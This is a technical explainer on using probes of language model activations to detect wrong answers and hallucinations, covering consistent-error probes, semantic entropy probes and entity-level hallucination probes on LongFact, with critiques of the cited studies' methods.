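A model can get a question wrong because it is guessing or because it reliably produces the same wrong answer. To separate these cases, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the results. A question was "consistently correct" if at least half the answers were right, and "consistently incorrect" if one wrong answer dominated. It was labeled "many answers" if the model gave more than ten different answers, and "two competing" if a right and a wrong answer each came up at least five times, at similar rates.

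When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, for instance, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave more than 20 different names, and the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once.

They then trained probes on activations from the greedy answer to distinguish each type of question from all the others. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for "many answers" and 0.81 to 0.88 for "consistently correct". It was only 0.61 to 0.68 for "two competing", about as low as the 0.59 to 0.67 for "consistently incorrect". So on factual questions, activations seem to indicate much more clearly whether the model has a settled answer than whether that answer is true.

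These scores do not directly measure how many confident errors a probe misses, because each probe had to separate its own type of error from other errors as well as from correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete factual sentences and divided the errors by how strongly each depended on the subject of the sentence. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is probably drawing on a real association between Obama and Chicago, whereas a model that names a random city for an obscure person has no such association.

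The study measured how much the model's answers depended on the subject by blocking the model's attention to the subject and recording how much its output probabilities changed. An error counted as association-driven if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. On Llama-3-8B, detectors that use the model's internal states scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating the other errors from correct answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for the association-driven ones.

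This result comes partly from the cut-off, which selects errors that resemble correct answers in how they use the subject. But Cheang and colleagues found similar patterns in parts of the model that they had not used for sorting. Association-driven errors made up 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors overall (1,406 of 8,787). For the most popular subjects, 14% of all responses were association-driven errors and 34% were other errors, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that is hard to detect. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones, so a benchmark full of obscure subjects may overstate how well a detector would work in use.

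Consistent errors are easier to detect on some tasks than on others. In Orgad and colleagues' results, the AUROC for "consistently incorrect" was 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias and 0.69 to 0.91 on Math. Mistakes on those tasks may follow patterns that a probe can learn, such as a preference for stereotypes, whereas wrong facts about different Welsh towns have little in common.

### Letting the probe choose an answer

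Orgad and colleagues also used their probes to choose among the 30 sampled answers, taking the one rated most likely to be correct. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of the greedy answer and the most common answer.

| Model | TriviaQA: greedy | TriviaQA: most common | TriviaQA: probe's choice | Math: greedy | Math: most common | Math: probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
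| Mistral-7B | 63% | 65% | 62% | 25% | 49% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 67% | 71% | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 68% | 68% | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 71% | 73% | 89% | 91% | 91% |

The largest gains came on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. On these TriviaQA questions, the probe's choice from Mistral-7B-Instruct's 30 sampled answers was right 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice and 11% for the model's greedy answer. For one question, the probe chose the correct answer, "Blaenavon", even though the other 29 samples were "Caerleon". Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the right answer internally and still usually give a wrong one.

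This is compatible with the low scores for detecting consistent errors. The probe compares two answers to the same question when it chooses between "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon", but to flag "Caerleon" as an error, it has to compare it with answers to thousands of other questions. The probe can also choose the right answer only if the model produces it at least once in 30 tries.

Using the probe to choose an answer can also lower accuracy. On TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got right, the most common answer was correct 99% of the time and the probe's choice 89%. Nobody can know in advance which type a question belongs to, so the overall gain on TriviaQA is much smaller than the gain on the best type. Probes are attractive because they need little compute, and sampling 30 answers loses that advantage. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study models, not as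 a fix for errors.

### Newer models

The models in these tests are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and Orgad and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Later work has found signals of correctness in some newer models, but it used other tasks or token positions, so its results are not directly comparable with these scores.

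Ashuach and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen-3-32B and found the same overall pattern. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) applies linear probes to Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions, but the probes predict whether the model will endorse its first answer and whether its second attempt will be right. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) predicts Qwen3 models' success on mathematics problems and reports Brier scores, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. The scores were 0.157 for the 1.7B model and 0.121 for the 14B model. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25 on right-or-wrong outcomes.

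*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe on Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its text through the same layers repeatedly. The probe reads the first 48 tokens of a response and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The test includes only responses that have not stated an answer within those tokens. The probe's AUROC is 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that uses the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The size of this advantage is uncertain because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong (the 0.118 gap has an interval from 0.032 to 0.206). The probe also did not beat every text-only method across questions.

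## How are semantic entropy probes trained and tested?

Semantic entropy probes (SEPs) can be trained without reference answers, because their labels depend only on whether the model's answers to a question agree in meaning. Accuracy probes, which are truthfulness probes that learn whether the model's answers were right, need a reference answer for every training question. Kossen and colleagues reason that a model will keep answering "Paris" if it has learned the capital of France, but may answer "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin" on successive tries if it hasn't.

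### From ten answers to an entropy score

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, before the probes existed, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. For each question, Kossen and colleagues first have the model write one answer by greedy decoding and save the activations from that run for the probe. To compute semantic entropy, they then have the model write ten more answers at temperature 1, picking each token at random according to its computed probabilities. They exclude the least likely tokens.

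Next, software groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. For example, "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a meaning, but "It's a French city" differs from "It's Paris" because it doesn't entail that the city is Paris. The software takes the answers one at a time, adding each to an existing cluster if the answer and a member of that cluster entail each other, and otherwise starting a new cluster. A small language model called DeBERTa-Large judges entailment for short answers, and GPT-3.5 judges it for sentence-length answers.

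The entropy then depends only on the sizes of the clusters:

H = −Σ (n_k / N) ln(n_k / N)

Here n_k is the number of answers in cluster k, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all clusters. With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model is asked ten times what year Ada Lovelace published her notes. Six answers mean 1843, three mean 1848 and one means 1851. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

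Some models often make confident mistakes of this last kind. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, plotted the semantic entropy of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions and found that a large group of them, both right and wrong, had entropy at or near zero.

The formula printed by Kossen and colleagues divides each cluster's count by the number of clusters, whereas the one above divides it by the number of answers. In the Lovelace example, their formula would give "shares" of 2, 1 and 0.33 and an entropy of −1.02, but entropy cannot be negative. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they describe the share in words as the fraction of answers in the cluster. *ShED-HD* (2025) reproduces the formula. Two later papers on estimating semantic entropy divide by the number of answers: *Estimating Semantic Alphabet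 Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025).

### Splitting the scores into high and low

Kossen and colleagues label each entropy score "high" or "low", partly so that they can compare SEPs with accuracy probes, whose labels also have two values. They choose the threshold between high and low by least squares. For every possible threshold, they split the questions into those that score below it and those that score above it, then add up the squared differences between each question's score and the mean of its group. They use the threshold with the smallest total.

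For example, five questions might have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30. The threshold falls between 0.90 and 1.61 because that split gives the lowest total squared error, 0.65. The next best split, between 0.33 and 0.90, gives 1.03. The Lovelace question, at 0.90, is therefore labeled "low" despite its three different answers. Among easier questions, the same score might be labeled "high", because the threshold depends on the whole collection.

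The exact rule for labeling questions by entropy seems to matter little. Kossen and colleagues also tried putting equal numbers of questions in each group, which worked slightly less well. Graded labels between 0 and 1 brought no improvement in early trials. For Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers, dropping the training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, where the label is least clear, helped a little.

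### Fitting the probe

The probe is a logistic regression with the same formula as other linear probes. It outputs the probability that the question has high semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues collected 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length answers, and used the same numbers for the accuracy probes.

Researchers train separate probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer, just before the marker that ends the response. A system could use the prompt probes to decline a question before generating any text, while the answer probes can also take into account what the model wrote.

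In the charts that compare layers, each probe reads one activation from one layer. For the summary tables and bar charts, Kossen and colleagues joined the activations of five adjacent layers into one vector, which has 20,480 numbers per example for Llama-2-7B. For each kind of probe, they chose the layers that did best on familiar data. For Llama-2-7B, these were layers 28 to 32 for the SEP and 18 to 22 for the accuracy probe.

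Because SEPs need no reference answers, researchers could train them on any questions, including ones nobody has answered. Kossen and colleagues suggest using this to build much larger training sets, though they did not try it. The benefit may be limited. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on Qwen-3-8B with varying amounts of data and found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples. Labelling each question for an SEP also requires generating ten extra answers and comparing them.

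### Questions, answers and models

All four datasets in the SEP experiments consist of factual questions:

- TriviaQA has general trivia questions with short answers.
- SQuAD has questions that people wrote about passages from Wikipedia.
- BioASQ has biomedical questions, which experts based on research abstracts. Some have a single correct answer and others have several.
- NQ Open has questions that people typed into Google's search engine.

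The models normally received only the question. That probably helps explain their poor results on SQuAD, where some questions make little sense without the accompanying passage. Llama-2-7B answered 65% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 43% for BioASQ, 38% for NQ Open and 24% for SQuAD.

Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on short answers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. They also tested them on what they call long-form answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, but they prompted the models for only "a single brief but complete sentence". These answers averaged about 100 characters, compared with about 15 for the short ones. The results therefore cover answers of a phrase or a sentence, not the paragraphs that chatbots usually write.

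### Predicting semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues first tested how well SEPs predict semantic entropy itself. For short answers, AUROC reached 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and generally rose towards the later layers. Probes that read the last token of the prompt did only slightly worse than those that read the end of the answer, so most of the signal is present before the model starts to write. With sentence-length answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network. They suggest that this is because the final layers mainly predict the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the fact in question.

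Some of this success comes from an easy pattern in the questions. On BioASQ, Llama-2-7B's SEP had a very high AUROC even in the earliest layers, where a model has done little processing. BioASQ was the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. If every answer means either yes or no, there are at most two clusters, and the entropy cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. For open questions, the entropy can reach 2.30 nats, and a weak model's answers often fall into many clusters. A probe that recognised yes-or-no questions would therefore get many labels right without detecting anything about what the model knows.

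### The added-context test

To check that SEPs respond to the model's uncertainty and not just to superficial features of the question, Kossen and colleagues made the questions easier. TriviaQA comes with background passages that make the answers easy to find. They normally leave these out, but for this test they put the passage before each question and ran Llama-2-7B again. The SEP was trained only on prompts without passages.

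With the passage, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. An entropy of 1.84 is slightly more than six equally common meanings would give, and 0.50 is the entropy of ten answers when eight share one meaning and two share another. Most of the SEP's predicted probabilities of high entropy were around 0.9 without the passage, and they also shifted downwards with it.

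A probe that had only memorised which topics are difficult should not have responded like this, because the questions stayed the same. But the passage also made the prompts longer and changed their format, and either change could have shifted the activations. Kossen and colleagues report no control with irrelevant passages of similar length, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the answer being available. They also don't explain why the starting accuracy here is 26%, far below the 64.8% their own table gives for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA without passages.

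### Predicting wrong answers

Kossen and colleagues then use the SEP's probability of high entropy as a score for detecting wrong answers. On familiar tasks, SEPs do this about as well as accuracy probes, even though SEPs are trained without correct answers. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average gap ranged from 0.020 AUROC in favour of the accuracy probe to 0.028 in favour of the SEP. Phillips and colleagues later found the two almost equal on BioASQ (0.723 for SEPs and 0.721 for accuracy probes, averaged over four models), but accuracy probes were ahead on TriviaQA (0.801 against 0.745).

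SEPs did better than accuracy probes on tasks that the probes had not seen in training. The table gives their average lead, with the standard error across datasets.

| Model | Answers | SEP's lead on unseen tasks (AUROC points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | One sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
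| Llama-3-70B | One sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

Kossen and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of how they split training and test data. In the main text, they train each probe on one dataset and test it on the others. In the captions of two layer-by-layer charts, they train it on every dataset except the one under test. According to the appendix, they trained each probe on a single dataset for the tables and bar charts, which include the figures above. The TriviaQA score, for instance, is the average score of three probes, trained on SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open respectively. The appendix does not mention the layer-by-layer charts, so the probes in those may have been trained on three datasets at once.

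"Unseen" also has a narrow meaning here. Every test moved a probe from one set of factual questions to another, with answers of the same length. No test moved one from trivia to arithmetic, or from short phrases to essays. SEPs transferred better than accuracy probes but did not match semantic entropy computed from ten fresh answers.

### Two explanations for the better transfer

Kossen and colleagues suggest that SEPs may hold up better on new tasks because semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so activations should reflect it directly. Correctness depends on the outside world, and its labels can be wrong. For short answers, the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, which can mark a right answer as wrong because of its phrasing. As support, they note that on familiar data, SEPs predict entropy with a clearly higher AUROC than accuracy probes achieve for correctness.

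The other explanation is that accuracy probes learn patterns specific to their training dataset, such as the model doing badly in a field that rarely comes up elsewhere. An SEP may instead detect something more general, such as the model's failure to retrieve the relevant facts.

Noisy labels alone do not convincingly explain why accuracy probes fell behind SEPs on unfamiliar tasks. If noise made correctness hard to learn, accuracy probes should also have fallen behind on familiar tasks, but they roughly matched SEPs there. The high AUROC for predicting entropy is also weak evidence, since the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ show that entropy can be easy to predict for uninteresting reasons. The noise explanation is more convincing if the labelling mistakes are systematic, though it then overlaps with the other explanation. A probe could learn which kinds of answer the word-overlap rule tends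 to reject in one dataset, then apply that pattern to another dataset where it no longer helps.

Two changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations. The first is to relabel the same answers with a more reliable judge and retrain the accuracy probes. If noisy labels are responsible, the probes' scores on new tasks should rise towards those of the SEPs. Srey and colleagues did part of this with Qwen-3-8B, comparing training labels from word overlap, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and a language model judge. The judge's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC, so label quality matters, but they did not test whether it explains why SEPs do better on unseen tasks.

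The second change is to train on several datasets at once, so that patterns specific to one of them become less useful. If the accuracy probes then catch up with the SEPs, dataset-specific learning was probably the main problem. If the captions of Kossen and colleagues' layer-by-layer charts are accurate, SEPs kept their lead even with three training datasets, which would count against this explanation. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports it, however. They trained correctness probes on answers supplied by the datasets and already marked right or wrong, which avoided word-overlap errors. Probes trained on one dataset still performed close to chance on others, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Because the answers were supplied, the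 results may not carry over fully to a model's own mistakes.

A different approach is to look for separate signals of uncertainty and correctness inside the model. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were associated only with uncertainty, some only with incorrect answers, and some with both. Three of the mixed features, all from one layer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79. Researchers could train a separate probe on each group and test which probes transfer. If the explanation based on internal states is right, the probes trained on uncertainty features should transfer best.

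Better transfer does not solve the problem of confident mistakes. Cho and colleagues also trained probes on stand-ins for entropy and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the probes failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Each TruthfulQA question comes with both correct and incorrect answers, and semantic entropy cannot distinguish them because it has one value per question. However, an activation can contain information that the sampled answers do not. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives the example of a mathematics question to which a small Qwen model kept giving the same wrong answer. The semantic entropy was low, but the model's activation lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe trained on entropy labels would learn to ignore that signal.

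### Cheaper and more accurate entropy labels

Ten answers are a small sample for estimating entropy. If a model's answers are spread evenly over 20 meanings, the true entropy is ln 20, or about 3.00, but the usual estimate from ten answers cannexceed ln 10, or about 2.30. This estimate is too low on average because it leaves out meanings that did not appear in the sample.

McCabe and colleagues measured this error by comparing the ten-answer estimate with one based on 100 answers. Across five models, the error was largest on BioASQ, with a mean squared error between 1.64 and 2.04. Their correction reduced this to between 0.69 and 0.83. BioASQ questions can have up to 15 reference answers, so part of the spread comes from a model giving different correct answers, and measuring it more accurately does not make it a sign of wrong answers.

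The correction uses the number of meanings that appeared only once, because many such meanings suggest that further sampling would turn up new ones. Suppose ten answers to one question split five and five between two meanings, and ten answers to another split eight, one and one among three. The ordinary formula gives 0.69 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. The first estimate doesn't change, since neither meaning appeared only once. The second question has two meanings that did, and a standard version of the correction raises its estimate to about 1.00.

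This reversal can change the labels used to train an SEP. With a threshold of 0.66, the first question would be labeled high and the second low under the original scores, but both would be high under the corrected scores. With a threshold of 0.8, both would be low under the original scores, and only the second would be high under the corrected scores. But if a correction raised every score by the same proportion, the least-squares threshold would rise with them and no label would change. A large improvement in the entropy estimates may therefore make little difference to the probe.

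Ciosek and colleagues reduce the number of sampled answers needed to estimate semantic entropy. Their method starts with a range of plausible values for the entropy, narrows it with each answer, and stops once the estimate is precise enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones. It also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which the simple count ignores. It detected hallucinations as well as the standard method did, using 59% as many samples. If the same saving applied to SEP training, the 2,000 short-answer questions would need about 11,800 sampled answers instead of 20,000. This would reduce the computation needed to train the probe but not to run it, since the finished probe already avoids sampling. Ciosek and colleagues note that their method and SEPs could work together.

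Two other estimators are designed for small samples. *SENECA* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than existing methods in simulations on 72 distributions. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) found that its correction helped most when the number of answers was smallest, so it might help SEPs by allowing more questions to be labelled with fewer answers each.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small network to predict the whole distribution of meanings from an activation, instead of a high-or-low label, and then calculates entropy from that prediction without sampling. The distribution keeps information that a single label loses, such as whether the answers form two distant groups or many similar ones. The method still uses SEPs to choose the network's input layer. It trains linear probes on every layer to predict high or low entropy and picks the layer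 where they do best.

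## How are probes tested on invented entities in long answers?

Token-level probes are meant to show which parts of a long answer are doubtful, so testing them requires labels on individual details, not just on whole answers.

### HalluEntity

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) introduced HalluEntity, an early dataset with labels of this kind, in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (published as *HalluEntity*). It contains 157 biographies by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) from FActScore, an earlier project that had split each biography into short statements and checked them against Wikipedia. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o map the verdicts back onto the original wording, then corrected its labels by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", only "Ramos Mejia" is labeled as hallucinated, because the date is right but the place is wrong.

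The dataset has 18,785 entities, about 120 per biography, and 15% of them count as hallucinated. Every piece of the text belongs to an entity. Even "he", "on" and full stops are entities, and they always count as correct.

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on token probabilities, but no probes. They ran 17 open models on biographies written by ChatGPT and computed the scores from the probabilities each model gave to the words. With Llama-3-8B, the probability of each token had an AUROC of only 0.57, while the best method, Focus, reached 0.78. Focus sets the score to zero for words unlikely to carry facts and passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones. Some of its advantage probably comes from ignoring words like "he" and "on", since Focus still flagged many correct names. Its best F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.26 for flagging everything.

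Token probabilities may detect hallucinations poorly partly because of where errors occur in a sentence. The models tended to be least confident about the first few words, where hallucinations were rarest. In each sentence, 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Using a larger model rarely helped. Yeh and colleagues suggested combining token probabilities with probes.

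### LongFact and LongFact++

Obeso and colleagues kept the focus on entities but needed far more text to train probes on. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 to draw out long factual answers. They found that these prompts often led to vague replies, so they built LongFact++, which is about ten times as large and has four kinds of prompt:

- About 20,000 questions on narrow topics. Claude Sonnet listed 1,000 topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and a language model then wrote 20 questions on each.
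- 500 requests for biographies of well-known people.
- About 1,000 requests to discuss a research topic and give references throughout.
- 500 requests for the background of landmark US court cases.

Every prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. This gives the annotator plenty to check, but it also pushes models to state details they might otherwise leave out, so they may invent more here than in ordinary use.

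LongFact and LongFact++ contain only prompts. Each model writes its own answers of up to 2,048 tokens, so the answers need new labels for every model. Every model gets the same test prompts, 1,000 from LongFact and 1,000 from LongFact++. The LongFact++ prompts are split evenly among medicine, law, citations and biographies.

Labelling entities also avoids a shortage of examples from one class. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses the same LongFact prompts but gives each response a single label. With answers of up to 256 tokens, 864 of the 956 training responses from Llama-3.1-8B counted as hallucinated. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, only 35 of 981 from Llama-3.3-70B did. When entities have their own labels, a single answer usually supplies examples of both classes.

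### Annotation with web search

Claude 4 Sonnet uses web search to label the entities. It must copy each entity word for word so that software can find the matching tokens.

The annotator sometimes hallucinates too. In one case, it rejected the claim that Accel Partners had invested $5 million in Facebook, although the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. Obeso and colleagues therefore discard any span that does not exactly match the text, but this does not correct wrong verdicts on the spans that remain.

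Dates, people and organisations are the most common entities. The median span is 5 tokens long, and about one in ten has 13 or more. Typical spans are "43.5 meters", "Justice Scalia" and "four children together". Annotating one answer takes about 45 seconds and costs about $0.70. At that price, annotating the roughly 22,000 long answers used for training would cost about $15,000. Obeso and colleagues released the labelled answers so that others don't have to pay for the annotation again.

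### Training the probe on spans

Every token in an entity gets the same label, so a probe that matched the labels exactly would give "born" a high score whenever the year in "born in 2002" is wrong. The training loss has a second term to prevent this.

Both parts use binary cross-entropy, which measures how badly a score p fits a label y:

BCE(y, p) = −ln(p) if y = 1 (hallucinated), and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

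It is close to 0 when the score fits the label and grows quickly when the probe is confidently wrong. The full loss is

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i for i in s)

The first sum covers every token i in the answer, and the second covers every annotated entity span s. The number ω controls the balance between them.

Suppose the model splits "born in 2002" into the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02", and only "02" is wrong. The probe scores them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before any weighting, the token-wise loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32. Nearly all of it comes from the three correct tokens, so training would raise their scores.

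The span-maximum loss uses only the highest score, 0.9, so it is just 0.11. If the date were correct, this loss would be 2.30 for the same scores, and training would lower the score of "02". The loss is therefore small for an invented entity if at least one score is high, but for a correct entity only if all scores are low.

Obeso and colleagues raise ω from 0 to 1 during training, which shifts weight from the token-wise loss to the span-maximum loss. The span-maximum loss adjusts the probe through only the highest-scoring token in each entity, and early in training that may be the wrong token. The token-wise loss trains the probe on every token while it learns roughly what a hallucinated entity looks like. The span-maximum loss then lets it focus on the tokens that matter most.

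The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others. Without it, a probe could get a low token-wise loss by giving nearly every token a low score, because most tokens are outside entities and have the label 0. The weight also limits the harm from errors that the annotator missed. Their tokens also have the label 0, but flagging them adds fairly little to the loss.

Once ω reaches 1, tokens outside entities no longer affect training. They don't affect the test either, because it scores only annotated entities, each by its highest-scoring token. A probe could therefore give high scores to words outside entities without lowering its AUROC. Using the highest score also gives longer entities more chances to score high.

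### Results on LongFact and TriviaQA

The main probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They were trained on about 22,000 long answers and 3,000 short TriviaQA answers, written by the two Llama models and three others. Obeso and colleagues compare the probes with detectors that use only the model's output. Token entropy measures how spread out the next token's probabilities are, and perplexity measures how improbable the chosen token was. To measure semantic entropy for an entity in a long answer, they restart the model just before the entity, sample ten short continuations and compare their meanings.

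The table gives AUROC, with recall at 10% false positives in brackets.

| Detector | LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 (36%) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.90 (75%) | 0.81 (50%) |
| Token entropy | 0.74 (29%) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.94 (86%) | 0.84 (55%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 (27%) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.91 (75%) | 0.81 (55%) |
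| Linear probe | 0.85 (59%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.92 (76%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 (68%) | 0.90 (72%) | 0.97 (91%) | 0.98 (95%) |

On LongFact with the 70B model, the linear probe scores 0.87 and the LoRA probe 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy may do worse on long answers because true continuations of a sentence can also differ in meaning. The probes' advantage over output-based detectors is less consistent on TriviaQA. With the 8B model, token entropy scores 0.94 on that dataset and the linear probe 0.92, and only the LoRA probe scores higher than token entropy.

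The LongFact++ scores are slightly higher than those on LongFact. With the 70B model, the linear probe reaches 0.89 and the LoRA probe 0.93. Obeso and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, using only 2,000 long answers from each model. On LongFact, these linear probes scored 0.82 to 0.85 and the LoRA probes 0.87 to 0.89, so useful probes do not seem to need the full 25,000 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were similar for dates, people, organisations and other common entity types.

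*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* covers larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters. Its probes perform comparably to methods that sample many answers, but they need only one answer and use up to 100 times less computation.

The LoRA probe for the 70B model has a recall of 72% at a 10% false positive rate. If 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, it would flag 72 of them, along with 90 of the 900 correct ones.

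Answers to LongFact++ prompts can contain a much larger share of hallucinations than that. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B answered LongFact++ prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the entities. An average answer had about 65 entities, and Gemini found support for 42 of them. On such an answer, a probe with the same recall and false positive rate would correctly flag about 16 of the other entities, miss about six hallucinated ones, and wrongly flag about 4 of the supported ones.

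### A nonlinear probe on the same text

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and changed the training loss, for example by giving more weight to tokens that are hard for the probe to classify. On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for their own linear probe.

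Liang and Wang's probe scored 0.953 on answers from the same model and prompt set as the Qwen test of Obeso and colleagues, where a linear probe scored 0.838 and a LoRA probe scored 0.895. But Liang and Wang score each token rather than each entity, which gives long entities more weight, so the higher score does not show that their probe is better than the LoRA probe.

Their comparison with their own linear probe is fairer, but the gain looks smaller when measured by recall at a 10% false positive rate, which rises only from 69% to 70%. Their results also seem to contain a mistake, because the AUROC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places for every probe and dataset. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since AUROC covers all thresholds and accuracy only one.

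### What a LoRA probe does to the model

A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged, but a LoRA probe alters the layers before the one it reads. It replaces a weight matrix W in those layers with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A have width 16, then B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training adjusts B and A so that the model's activations become more useful to the probe.

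The same adjustments can alter what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limit this with a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

They tried two penalties, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is 0 if the two are identical.

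The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the changed model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty (λ = 0.01) | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
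| LoRA, KL penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The main LongFact score of 0.89 for this model comes from the version with the weak next-token penalty, whose answers GPT-4.1 chose only 34% of the time. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty, which avoids nearly all of this loss in answer quality and lowers AUROC by only 0.004. Another option is to generate the answer with the original model and use the changed copy only for scoring, but then every token has to pass through both models.

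Some of the changes may be welcome. Obeso and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes became more cautious when the probe read the last layer and the penalty was weak. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B confidently named the wrong referee for a match. The version with LoRA also gave a wrong name, but added that it could not confirm it. In another example, the version with LoRA listed studies and then wrote that it couldn't find them. Both are selected examples.

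### How accurate are the labels?

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two main ways. First, a person looked up 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing the labels and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The check covers only entities that Claude had marked, so it can't measure how many errors Claude overlooked.

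To measure how accurately Claude identifies errors, researchers had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as dialogue and plant errors such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude found 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

Claude correctly labelled every span it marked that overlapped a planted error, so the 175 errors it missed were ones it had not marked. The LongFact test scores only marked entities, so it would leave out errors like these. If they are harder for probes to detect than the errors Claude finds, the reported recall is too high.

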